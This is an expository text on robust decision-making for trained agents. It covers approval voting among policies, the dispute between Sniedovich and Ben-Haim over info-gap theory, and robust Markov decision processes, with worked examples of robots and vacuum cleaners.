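Plurality voting can split the vote between similar options. If errors between 0 and 1 are weighted equally, A is best for 67% of them and B for 33%, so A wins. But suppose training produces three near-copies of A, each best by a small margin for a third of the errors where A was best. Each copy gets about 22% of the votes, and B wins. Approval voting avoids this because one model can count as a vote for all three copies. This matters for trained agents because a developer can easily save many similar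 versions of one policy.

The argument works only if the requirement is a fixed number. Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding or removing an option can change which of the others ranks first. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed requirement, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If no available policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

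The voting argument shows only that approval voting is better than plurality voting in this respect. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that some other voting method without a threshold might be better than both, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence.

### Conflicts with dominance and expected value

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Suppose policy G returns 75 − 10u, always 5 less than B. If the required return is 60, both policies are acceptable for every error u between 0 and 1, so a developer who only counts acceptable cases has no reason to prefer B, even though B dominates G.

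Info-gap robustness does rank B above G, because B tolerates an error of 2 and G only 1.5. But it can still produce a tie between a dominated policy and the one that dominates it. If a policy earned exactly 70 for every error up to 1 and matched B beyond that, it would be as robust as B at a requirement of 70, despite earning less for every error below 1. The dominated policy can never be more robust, provided the developer uses the same uncertainty sets for both. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a good choice, which leaves the decision-maker free to reject dominated options on other grounds.

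The conflict with expected value is harder to remove. If the required return is 70 and all errors from 0 to 1 are equally likely, A has the higher expected return, 80 against 75, but it falls short of the requirement a quarter of the time, while B never does. The two rules disagree because expected return counts the points A earns above 70 and robust satisficing does not.

Which rule makes more sense depends on what the points are worth. If a return below 70 means the robot falls down the stairs, ignoring the extra points is reasonable. If 69 is almost as good as 71, the developer gives up 5 points on average to meet a limit that hardly matters.

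### The complete-class objection

Bayesians, who think rational choice requires probabilities, have a more general objection. A decision rule is a Bayes rule if it gives the best average result for some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, any other rule can be replaced by a Bayes rule that does at least as well whatever the truth is. Under more general conditions, the replacement may have to be a limit of Bayes rules, which comes arbitrarily close to the best average result along some sequence of priors.

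Suppose policy F returns 88 − 26u, where the error u is again between 0 and 1. Neither A nor B dominates F, because F beats B when there is no error and beats A when the error is 1. But tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected return of 90 − 25u, which is higher than F's return for every error. F is also not the best choice under any prior, because it beats A only if the average error is above 0.86 and beats B only if the average error is below 0.5.

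In Wald's theory, under weak restrictions, the maximin choice is also a Bayes rule. It is the best choice for the *least favourable* prior, the one that makes the best achievable average result as low as possible. For A and B, that prior puts all its probability on an error of 1. A developer who picks B by maximin therefore makes the same choice as one who is sure that the wheels slip twice as far as predicted.

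In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) concluded that a careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, which express a person's own degrees of belief. By then he considered minimax rules ill-founded. He acknowledged that these views were controversial and that he wasn't claiming a mathematical proof.

The usual reply is that the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use. A is the best choice for any prior with an average error below two thirds, and B for any prior with a higher average. Both are admissible, so the theorem doesn't help the developer choose between them. Wald thought that a prior often doesn't exist or is unknown, and he discussed Bayes rules mainly because he needed them for his theorems.

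The Bayesian objection still provides a useful check on choosing B. If return measures everything the developer cares about, B makes sense only if the average error is at least two thirds. A developer whose earlier simulators underestimated slip by about 10% would find an average error that large hard to believe, and would need another reason to choose B, such as serious consequences of falling below the requirement.

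## Does robustness around an estimate help when the estimate is poor?

Info-gap robustness measures how far the truth can lie from the best estimate before a policy fails. If that estimate is little better than a guess, it isn't clear why a developer should care so much about the models near it. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who also wrote the critical reviews of info-gap publications, has raised this objection since 2006. In his first peer-reviewed article on the subject, *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he argued that info-gap theory ignores severe uncertainty rather than dealing with it.

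He uses "severe uncertainty" to mean that the estimate may be badly wrong, the range of possible values is vast or even unlimited, and the truth is no more likely to be near the estimate than near any other value.

### An older name for the same measure

Engineers have long used the *stability radius*, which is the distance from a system's normal operating values to the nearest values at which it becomes unstable. For an electricity network, it might be how far demand can move from its usual pattern before the voltage collapses. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, collects uses of the term going back to 1957.

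Replacing "stable" with "meets the requirement" turns the definition of a stability radius into the definition of info-gap robustness. Sniedovich's proof in *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* requires only this substitution. The largest circle that fits inside a policy's acceptable region, described earlier, therefore illustrates a stability radius.

Engineers use the stability radius for small disturbances around values they know fairly well, but Ben-Haim recommends the same measure, under the name info-gap robustness, for cases where the error may be enormous. Although the measure's age alone is no reason to reject it, its history matters because of this difference in use.

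### Rewriting robustness as maximin

Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich replies that it is a special case of Wald's maximin rule. In ordinary maximin, the developer picks a policy, an imagined opponent picks the worst model, and the payoff is the return. Sniedovich changes what the developer picks and what counts as the payoff:

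1. The developer picks a policy and also a radius h.
2. The opponent picks any model in U(h), the set of models within that radius.
3. The payoff is h if the policy's return under that model is at least R, and 0 if it isn't.

The opponent will pick a model under which the policy fails, if U(h) contains one. The guaranteed payoff is therefore h when the worst-case return W(h) is at least R, and 0 otherwise. The developer's best choice of radius gives

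max over h of [h if W(h) ≥ R, otherwise 0] = the largest h for which W(h) ≥ R,

which is the policy's robustness. For policy A with a requirement of 65, claiming a radius of 0.5 guarantees a payoff of 0.5, claiming 0.875 guarantees 0.875, and claiming 1 guarantees nothing, because A's return can then fall to 60. The best guaranteed payoff is 0.875, the robustness found earlier. Policy B can guarantee 1.5, so maximin in this form picks B, as info-gap does.

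In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always represent one rule as the other. A simpler way to do this keeps the return as the payoff. For errors within a radius of 1.5, B's worst-case return is 65 and A's is 40, so a developer using ordinary maximin would also choose B.

But he says the two rules differ for the person deciding, because that person may know the requirement and the range of errors independently. Suppose the developer needs a return of 85 and believes that the slip error lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary maximin still picks B, which can't reach 85, while info-gap picks A, the only policy that might.

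Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but as Ben-Haim correctly argues, the equivalence doesn't settle which rule a developer should use. Sniedovich says his main objection is that info-gap applies maximin only around a single estimate, not that it uses maximin at all.

### What lies beyond the radius

Nothing beyond the nearest failure affects the answer. A's robustness at a requirement of 65 is 0.875 whether the largest possible slip error is 1, 10 or 1,000. Sniedovich proves this for info-gap models in general. As long as the range of possibilities extends a little beyond the best policy's robustness, making it larger doesn't change the result. He calls the rest of the range "No Man's Land".

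He illustrates the problem with an investor who divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. The uncertainty sets are circles around the estimated returns. If the estimates are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset, which gives a robustness of about 7.2. If they are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. The robustness nearly doubles because the estimates are higher, even if the investor has no reason to trust them. When the two estimates always add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 moves the first asset's share of the budget from 0% to 100%.

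Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory's focus on the area around an estimate isn't justified when uncertainty is severe. Good data supporting the estimate would justify that focus, but then the uncertainty wouldn't be severe.

Some users of the theory have responded by adding an assumption. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Hall and Harvey assumed in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Ben-Haim's books contain no such assumption, and it partly brings back the probabilities that the theory was designed to avoid. The assumption is also too weak to justify the ranking.

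### Policies C and D

We can compare two new policies, C and D, when the estimated slip error is 0 but the true error could be anything up to 10. Policy C fails only if the error is between 0.5 and 0.6, perhaps because that amount of slip makes the robot turn at the top of the stairs, while any other amount makes it turn beside a wall. Policy D is acceptable up to an error of 1 and fails above that.

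C first fails at an error of 0.5 and D at an error of 1, so info-gap ranks D first. But C is acceptable over 99% of the range and D over only 10%. C's acceptable results beyond 0.6 don't improve its info-gap ranking, because every set large enough to include them also contains the errors between 0.5 and 0.6, where C fails.

These percentages treat all error sizes as equally likely, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. The table gives each policy's chance of failure under four assumptions about how likely each error size is. In the first three, the probability falls exponentially as the error grows, so small errors are more likely than large ones.

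| Assumption about the error | Chance that C fails | Chance that D fails | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average 0.2 | 3.2% | 0.7% | D |
| Exponential, average 0.5 | 6.7% | 13.5% | C |
| Exponential, average 1 | 5.8% | 36.8% | C |
| All errors from 0 to 10 equally likely | 1% | 90% | C |

The switch happens at an average error of about 0.36. Hall and Harvey's assumption holds in each of the first three rows, but info-gap picks the safer policy only in the first. D is the better choice here only if the probability of an error falls quickly enough with its size that errors above 1 are rare. The ranking is therefore sound only when the estimate is good, as Sniedovich argues.

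The example gives less support to the remedy he favours, which is to look for the worst case over the whole range. C and D both fail somewhere between 0 and 10. If all failures are equally bad, their worst cases are equal, and maximin over the full range can't rank one above the other. C's advantage is that it survives more of the range, which a worst-case rule doesn't measure.

### Ben-Haim's replies

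In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) replies to Sniedovich that the two rules suit different situations. Maximin suits an analyst who can say what the worst possible case is. But in some problems, such as long-range climate change or the release of a new species into an ecosystem, experts have models but can't responsibly put a limit on the models' errors. They can still ask how wrong the models could be before a plan became unacceptable.

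He also rejects the charge that the theory is local, because the developer calculates the radius in the analysis and doesn't fix it in advance. If the radius is small, the developer should have confidence in the policy only near the estimate, while a large radius extends that confidence over a wide range of errors. On this view, the method is working as intended when it produces a small radius, because that warns the developer.

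Ben-Haim says the requirement comes from what the decision-maker needs. A regulator may demand a failure rate below one in a million per year, or the owner of a firm may be satisfied if it survives another 40 years. The estimate, however poor, is the best information available, and an analyst who refuses to use imperfect models can't act at all. Ben-Haim makes this point by quoting John Locke's remark about a man who won't use his legs because he has no wings.

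These replies are stronger when a developer is judging one policy than when comparing several. If a policy tolerates every error up to 9 out of a possible 10, it hardly matters that the analysis began from a bad guess. Policies C and D tolerate errors only up to 0.5 and 1. Both are small compared with 10, so by Ben-Haim's own standard neither result justifies much confidence, but the rule still ranks D first. To recognise that 1 is small, the developer must also know that errors might reach 10, while the theory is meant for people who don't know how large the errors can be. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst has to judge whether a radius is large.

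### When the more robust policy is also likelier to succeed

Ben-Haim has a more technical defence too. Under certain conditions, the more robust of two policies also has the higher probability of meeting the requirement, even though nobody knows the probabilities. He calls this the *proxy property*, because robustness then serves as a proxy for the probability of success. Ben-Haim proves that it holds for a pair of policies under these conditions:

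- *One uncertain number:* the return depends on a single uncertain number and is monotonic in it. For both policies, the return only falls or stays level as the number rises, or for both it only rises or stays level.
- *Nesting:* larger uncertainty sets contain the smaller ones.
- *Positive, finite robustness:* both policies meet the requirement at some radius above zero, and neither meets it at every radius.
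- *No jumps:* at each policy's robustness, the harmful end of the uncertainty set moves continuously as the radius grows.
- *Coherence:* the uncertainty sets and the true probability distribution agree in a particular way.

To see what coherence means, suppose higher values of the uncertain number are harmful. Each policy then has a tipping point, the highest value at which it still meets the requirement. When two policies are compared, coherence holds if the policy with the higher probability that the number stays at or below its tipping point also has the greater distance from the top of its uncertainty set up to its tipping point. It must have the greater distance at both policies' robustness radii. Given the other conditions, the proxy property holds if and only if the sets and the distribution are coherent.

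In its general form, this theorem is little help in practice, because the probability that the number stays at or below the tipping point is the policy's probability of success. A developer who could check the first comparison would already know which policy was more likely to succeed, without needing to know how robust either one was.

Ben-Haim's special cases are more useful. If the uncertainty sets and the probability distribution are the same for both policies, coherence follows from the other conditions. For example, when the requirement is 65, B meets it at every slip error where A does, and also at errors between 0.875 and 1.5. So B is at least as likely as A to succeed under any shared distribution, and more likely if there is any chance of an error in that range.

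He gives the example of an animal that must gather 0.9 units of food by nightfall or starve. Its current site reliably yields 1 unit per day, and another site is estimated to yield 1.1. If the animal moves after 40% of the day, it survives as long as the new site yields at least 0.83. If it moves after 10% of the day, the new site must yield at least 0.89. Moving later is more robust and also the better bet under any distribution of the new site's yield.

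Another special case allows the distribution to vary with the policy. The developer must rescale the uncertain number so that it has the same distribution under every policy, and build the uncertainty sets on that scale. For a normal distribution, this means measuring how many standard deviations the number is from its mean. The developer needs to know how the mean and spread change from one policy to another, but doesn't need to know that the distribution is normal.

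C and D share the same uncertainty sets and the same distribution, and both have positive, finite robustness. But C violates the theorem's condition that the return be monotonic. As the error rises, C goes from acceptable to unacceptable and back again, so its return must fall and later rise. Because the theorem doesn't cover this pair, the example doesn't contradict the theorem, and we can't use the theorem to defend choosing D.

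For complicated problems, Ben-Haim suggests meeting the condition by combining the uncertain quantities into one number, if necessary the return itself. This works because every policy's return is monotonic in itself. But the uncertainty sets and the distribution now differ between C and D, so coherence is no longer guaranteed. If all errors up to 10 are equally likely, C is more likely to succeed. At a radius of 1, though, D's worst return still meets the requirement and C's doesn't, so D is ahead when worst returns are compared. Because the two comparisons disagree, coherence fails, and the proxy property fails too.

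Ben-Haim acknowledges that the conditions may not hold in practice. He suggests that animals and firms may come to use coherent sets through trial and error, because those that don't are less likely to survive. That may explain some behaviour in nature and markets, but it won't help a developer who has to choose one policy before its first use.

### Searching the whole range

The main alternative for people who distrust a single estimate is Robust Decision Making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND. Analysts test each plan in scenarios from across the whole range, look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) groups this method with info-gap because in both, analysts identify the dangerous scenarios before giving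 them probabilities.

With 1,000 errors spread evenly from 0 to 10, C would fail in about 10 runs and D in about 900. The developer would also see that C fails only when the error is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is more useful than a ranking because it suggests a repair. The robot could measure its own slip and take a different route whenever the value was near that range, and this might eliminate C's failures.

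But a sample can miss a narrow band. If the developer tests 20 errors picked at random, there is an 82% chance that none falls between 0.5 and 0.6, in which case C will look perfect. The developer would have to test about 300 to bring that chance below 5%, and about 30,000 if C failed only when two other quantities also fell within particular tenths of their ranges. An info-gap analysis searches for the nearest failure instead of sampling at random, so it may find such a band sooner if the band is close to the estimate.

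The developer must also choose the range and how densely to sample each part of it, which raises the problem of hidden probabilities discussed earlier.

*Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, says that a growing number of case studies show that methods of this kind work on real problems and needn't cost more than traditional ones. Lempert is one of its authors, so this assessment isn't independent.

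### The two methods on one problem

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied info-gap and Robust Decision Making to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. Hall had previously promoted info-gap, and Lempert had helped to invent Robust Decision Making. In their model, the climate might respond abruptly after passing an unknown threshold, which policymakers could learn about over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The methods also differed in the order of the analysis, how they treated gains and losses, and how they used imprecise information about probabilities.

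Advocates of the two methods worked together and reached similar advice, which is reassuring. But they studied only one problem, and nobody knows which emissions path is best, so their agreement can't show that either method is reliable.

In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich reviewed a draft of the study, which compared four strategies across 2,662 possible futures. He asked why anyone would measure robustness only near an estimate when there were few enough futures for a computer to check them all. He also complained that he couldn't check the results because the draft left out how the strategies were scored. Hall told him that the scores came from a computer program described elsewhere.

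According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both summarise trade-offs to inform the decision-maker's own judgement. Sniedovich called this a distortion and quoted several info-gap publications, including Ben-Haim's, that recommend choosing the most robust option. The quotations support him, but the draft's more modest position is easier to defend, because C and D are a problem only for someone who chooses by the ranking alone.

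### What remains in dispute

Ben-Haim and Sniedovich now disagree more about the uses of info-gap than about its mathematics. Both accept that info-gap robustness can be written as a maximin problem, and that a small radius supports confidence only near the estimate. Sniedovich also accepts that solid data or long experience can justify starting from a particular estimate. But in his 2022 review he still argues that info-gap is unsuitable for severe uncertainty, because a proper analysis has to cover the whole range of uncertainty or a representative sample of it. Ben-Haim thinks it is worth asking how much error a policy can tolerate, even when nobody knows that range.

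A developer can check whether this dispute matters for a particular choice by repeating the analysis from other starting estimates, as Sniedovich recommends. If the estimated slip error for A and B is 0.4 instead of 0, their robustness at a requirement of 65 falls to 0.475 and 1.1, and B still ranks first. Moving the estimate shortens both radii equally, so a poor estimate can't change which policy ranks first as long as both meet the requirement at the estimate. The ranking of C and D does depend on the estimate. From an estimate of 5, the nearest failure for C is 4.4 away, while D fails at the estimate itself and has zero robustness. Info-gap ranks D first only when the estimate is below 0.8, and ranks C first in the remaining 92% of the range.

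## How is a policy computed for the worst simulator in a set?

So far the developer has compared a short list of policies, but training has to choose from far more. A simulator with only 20 states and 4 actions allows about a trillion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. Each policy has its own worst model, so nobody could run the nested search described earlier on all of them. But if the uncertainty set meets one condition, a computer can find the policy with the highest worst-case return without listing them all.

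### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities can take any values in an uncertainty set. The aim is to find the maximin policy, which has the highest expected return under the worst transition probabilities in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973, but most current work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

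It helps to imagine an adversary who picks the transition probabilities from the set and wants the return to be as low as possible. In an ordinary problem, the Bellman equation says that a state's value is the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted average value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose the probabilities used in that average:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + g × min over p in U(s, a) of the average of V(next state) under p ].

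Here r(s, a) is the reward, g is the discount factor, and U(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities that the developer considers possible after action a in state s. V(s) is the highest worst-case return that any policy can guarantee from state s.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a robot has two actions and the discount factor is 0.95. The safe action pays 1 a step for ever, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The risky action pays 1.2 a step, but each time there is a probability q that the robot breaks down and earns nothing more. Its value is

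1.2 / (1 − 0.95(1 − q)).

If q is 0.01 in the simulator, the risky action's return is 20.2 and ordinary training picks it. If q may be as high as 0.03, the risky action's worst-case return is 15.3, so the robust choice is the safe action.

The risky action stops being the better choice once q exceeds about 0.0105, which is one extra breakdown in every 1,900 steps. A developer would need about 140,000 test steps to estimate q with a standard error of half that increase. The risky action gains less than 0.2 if the simulator is right, but loses 4.7 if q is 0.03.

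### Robust value iteration

A computer can solve the robust Bellman equation by repeated substitution:

1. Set V to 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in U(s, a) that give the lowest average of V over the next states.
3. Multiply that average by g, add the reward, and make the highest result for each state its new V.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V barely changes, then choose the action with the highest result in each state.

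In the example, the adversary always sets q to 0.03. In the first round, the safe action scores 1 and the risky one 1.2, so the risky action is chosen. After n rounds, V is the best worst-case return over n steps. The risky action scores higher in the first eight rounds because, over so few steps, its extra reward outweighs the danger of losing later rewards. V is then 7.34, so in the ninth round the safe action scores 1 + 0.95 × 7.34 = 7.97 and the risky one 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.97 × 7.34 = 7.96. The safe action scores higher in every later round too, and V is within 0.1 of 20 after 103 rounds.

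The procedure always converges because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 0.95. It converges more slowly when the discount factor is closer to 1.

Step 2 is the only addition to ordinary value iteration, and its difficulty depends on the shape of the set. With a total-variation set, the adversary moves as much probability as the radius allows from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Suppose three next states are worth 20, 10 and 0, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary change the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which lowers the average value from 16 to 14. With a Kullback–Leibler set, a standard formula reduces the search over probabilities to a search over a single number.

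The same procedure can find the policy with the greatest info-gap robustness, which is the policy computed at the largest radius where the best worst-case return still meets the requirement. The developer finds that radius by bisection.

### How much can a non-robust policy lose?

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) proved that ignoring model uncertainty can greatly reduce the worst-case return, even when the uncertainty set contains just the nominal model and one alternative. In some such problems, the best policy for the nominal model has a worst-case return at least c/(1 − g) below that of the robust policy, where c is a positive constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 1/(1 − g), so the non-robust policy's worst case can be as bad, in order of magnitude, as an arbitrary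 policy's.

This happens in a variant of the example where the risky action never causes a breakdown in the simulator, but the alternative model has q = 0.03. Ordinary training picks the risky action at any discount factor. When g is 0.99, the safe action is worth 100 and the risky action is worth 30 in the worst case. When g is 0.999, they are worth 1,000 and 39. The safe action's value grows without limit as g approaches 1, but under the alternative model the risky action can't earn more than 40 on average before the robot breaks down.

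The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Panaganti and Kalathil also tested policies for a gambler who bets on coin flips until they have $100 or nothing. They trained the policies for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then tested them on coins with worse odds. The ordinary policy's share of wins fell drastically, while the robust policy did consistently better. But they had built the uncertainty set around errors in that same coin's odds, so the test provides little evidence about errors that a developer hasn't thought of.

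### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each pair of state and action. This is correct only if the adversary can choose the error for each pair independently. A set that allows independent choices is called *rectangular*, because in a rectangle any horizontal position can go with any vertical one. In an *sa-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses independently for each pair of state and action. In an *s-rectangular* set, it chooses independently for each state, but the errors for different actions in the same state may be linked.

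Rectangularity makes the computation tractable because it lets the adversary choose transition probabilities in one state without restricting its choices in another, just as an ordinary policy chooses actions. For a fixed policy, the adversary's task is then an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions in each state are the transition probabilities allowed there and its reward is the robot's loss. A computer can solve this problem one state at a time.

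Rectangularity also keeps the best policy simple. With an sa-rectangular set, some best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. With an s-rectangular set that is also convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the best policy needs no memory but may have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which the best memoryless policy takes one of two actions about 73% of the time. A single error in the simulator affects both actions, and when it makes one worse it makes the other better, so mixing them limits the damage.

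### When one constant drives all the errors

Many simulator errors have a common cause, which a rectangular set ignores. Suppose the vacuum tries to cross a thick rug and then, whether or not it succeeds, starts cleaning a tiled kitchen. The grip of its wheels, f, is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. More grip helps it climb, so it gets over the rug and earns 10 points with probability 0.6 + 0.4f. More grip also drains the battery, so it finishes the kitchen and earns another 10 points with probability 1 − 0.4f. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is 16 for every value of f.

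With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose f = 0 on the rug and f = 1 in the kitchen, which gives a worst case of 12, although no real pair of wheels could produce that result. If another policy skips the rug and always earns 14, the robust method picks that policy, even though the first one earns 2 points more whatever the grip is.

Rectangularity adds no pessimism when the same value of the constant is worst everywhere. For example, if more slip lowers the return in every room, the adversary chooses maximum slip in every room anyway. Rectangularity is too pessimistic when errors partly cancel, or when many independent errors are unlikely to reach their limits together. The second problem made interval sets more pessimistic than ellipsoids.

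The usual computation also leaves out policies that learn what the constant is. In a vacuum version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the robot can go left or right from its dock, and it returns to the dock after each trip. One side always has dirt worth 1 point and the other never has any, but the developer doesn't know which. Without memory, the robot can do no better than toss a coin before each trip, for a worst-case return of 4.87 when g is 0.95. If it tosses a coin only for the first trip and remembers whether it found dirt, it can choose the correct side from then on, which raises the worst-case return to 9.27. Memory helps here because there are only two possible models. If the chance of dirt on the left could be anything from 0 to 1, with the chances for the two sides adding up to 1, the adversary would choose one half and the robot would have nothing useful to learn.

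### What happens without rectangularity?

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem, who proposed s-rectangular sets in 2013, also studied the problem without rectangularity. The best policy may then need to remember its whole history, and finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This remains true for convex sets, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. Even approximating a fixed policy's worst case is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

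Grand-Clément explains the difficulty with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues. In the proof, one-way roads join n towns. A traveller starts in one town and earns 1 point on each visit to it and nothing elsewhere. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and wants to delay the traveller's return. The probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1, so the adversary's choices in one town limit its choices in others.

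Under this rule, the average time between visits to the starting town is at most n steps. The worst-case return is at least 1/(1 − gⁿ), and it equals that value only if some route visits every town exactly once before coming back to the starting town. Deciding whether a map has such a route is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is NP-hard too. The traveller makes no decisions in this example, so the difficulty comes entirely from the adversary's linked choices.

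NP-hardness describes a problem's hardest cases, and a developer with one uncertain constant may not face one. To check a given policy, they can test it at 100 values of f across the range. Finding the best policy is harder, because the Bellman equation still has a solution but that solution may not equal the best worst-case return. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest condition that makes the equation correct for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor.

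In an *r-rectangular* set, a small number of shared factors determine the transitions in all states, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Such a set can represent errors with a common cause and still allows efficient computation. Neither the r-rectangular nor the s-rectangular class contains the other, so a developer has to decide which links between errors matter most.

### How many samples does robustness cost?

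Robust value iteration needs the nominal transition probabilities, but many simulators only produce samples of the next state. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, adapted Q-learning to this case. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every simulated step. Their robust version adds a worst-case correction to each update.

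Since the true probabilities are unknown, the set of errors that the correction allows for may include impossible ones, such as errors that would make a probability negative. If b measures how far this set extends beyond the correct one, the relative error in the final values is at most gb/(1 − g(1 + b)). With g = 0.95 and b = 0.01, this bound is 23%, and once b exceeds about 0.053 the theorem gives no guarantee.

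Another approach is to sample many next states for each state and action, estimate the probabilities, and run robust value iteration on the estimates. Studies of how many samples this takes assume that the developer can restart the simulator from any state as often as they like. For ordinary training, the number of samples needed for each state and action grows as 1/((1 − g)³ε²), where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, so halving ε takes four times as many samples.

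The drawbacks of robustness depend on how the set measures distance. Unlike total variation, the chi-squared distance squares each change and divides it by the nominal probability, so changes to rare events count heavily. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and nominal probabilities.

Panaganti and Kalathil gave some of the first bounds in 2022. Their KL bound contained a factor of e raised to the power 1/(1 − g), which is about 485 million when g is 0.95. Later proofs removed it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest KL bounds and lists the best earlier results for the other two distances.

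The table applies these bounds to the risky action, with a nominal breakdown probability of 0.01 and g = 0.95. For each distance, it gives the smallest radius that includes a higher breakdown probability, and the upper bound on the number of samples as a multiple of the number required for ordinary training. The bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

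| Distance | Radius to include 0.03 | Samples needed | Radius to include 0.21 | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 5 | 4.0 | 82 |
| KL | 0.013 | 7 | 0.46 | 82 |

For the smaller error, robust training requires little or nothing more than ordinary training. The best earlier KL bound would have given a multiple of about 2,000 instead of 7. For the larger error, the total-variation bound is lower than the bound for ordinary training, while the other two are far higher. A likely reason for the lower total-variation bound is that a large radius lets the adversary shift a lot of probability to the worst state at every step. Distant rewards then matter less, as they would with a lower discount factor.

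The KL figure of 82 may be too high. The lower bound that Wang and colleagues prove for that radius is about 15, so the true figure lies between the two. At very large radii the problem becomes easier again. Once the KL radius reaches the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the adversary can make any outcome that the simulator allows happen with certainty. The developer then only needs to know which outcomes are possible, which takes roughly 1/p samples for each state and action.

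All these samples come from the simulator. They show how accurately a developer can solve the robust problem, but provide no evidence that the uncertainty set contains the real environment.

### Setting a target instead of a radius

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) needs a radius for its set of models, and its guarantee doesn't cover models outside that set. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaces the radius with a target return that the user chooses. The policy must reach the target under the nominal model. Under any other model, it may fall short by an amount that grows with that model's distance from the nominal one.

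The method searches over occupancy measures, or discounted visit counts. From these a developer can recover the policy, because the share of a state's visits that go to an action is the probability of taking it there. The visits have to balance, since a robot can't leave a state more often than it starts or arrives there. Ruan and colleagues require, for every state s and every possible transition model p, that

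visits to s ≤ starts in s + g × arrivals in s under p + k(s) × distance from p to the nominal model.

The allowance k(s) limits how fast the imbalance in visits at state s may grow as the model moves away from the nominal one. At the nominal model the distance is zero, so the visits must balance exactly. The total reward from the visits must be at least the target, T. Among the solutions that meet these constraints, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of allowances, weighted if some states matter more.

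These allowances concern visits, but they also limit the loss of return. Multiply each state's inequality by the policy's value from that state under p, then add the inequalities together. If rewards are never negative, as Ruan and colleagues assume, the result is

return under p ≥ T − distance × sum over s of k(s) × value from s under p.

No value can exceed the maximum possible return, so making the allowances small limits how fast the return can fall below the target.

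The target can't exceed the best return under the nominal model, or no solution exists. If it equals that return, the method gives an ordinary optimal policy for the nominal model. A lower target permits smaller allowances and a more robust policy.

### How does this differ from info-gap robustness?

Info-gap robustness also starts from a required return, but it measures only how far the real environment can be from the simulator before the policy first misses that return. Ruan and colleagues limit how much the policy can fall short of the required return at any distance.

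The two methods can choose different policies for the robot with the safe and risky actions. In this example, only the breakdown probability is uncertain. For a target of 20 or less, both methods pick the safe action, which always earns 20. For a target of 20.1, the safe action earns too little even if the simulator is right.

The best policy under info-gap is then to always take the risky action, which meets the requirement until the breakdown probability reaches 0.0102. The robust satisficing policy takes the risky action only 55% of the time, just often enough to earn a return of 20.1 under the nominal model. The table compares the two policies' returns.

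| Breakdown probability | Always risky (info-gap) | Risky 55% of the time (robust satisficing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.17 | 20.10 |
| 0.0102 | 20.10 | 20.06 |
| 0.03 | 15.3 | 16.9 |

The mixed policy has zero info-gap robustness, because any increase in breakdowns takes it below the required 20.1. But it loses less when the simulator is badly wrong. Info-gap makes more sense if any shortfall is a disaster, and the other method makes more sense if the size of the shortfall matters.

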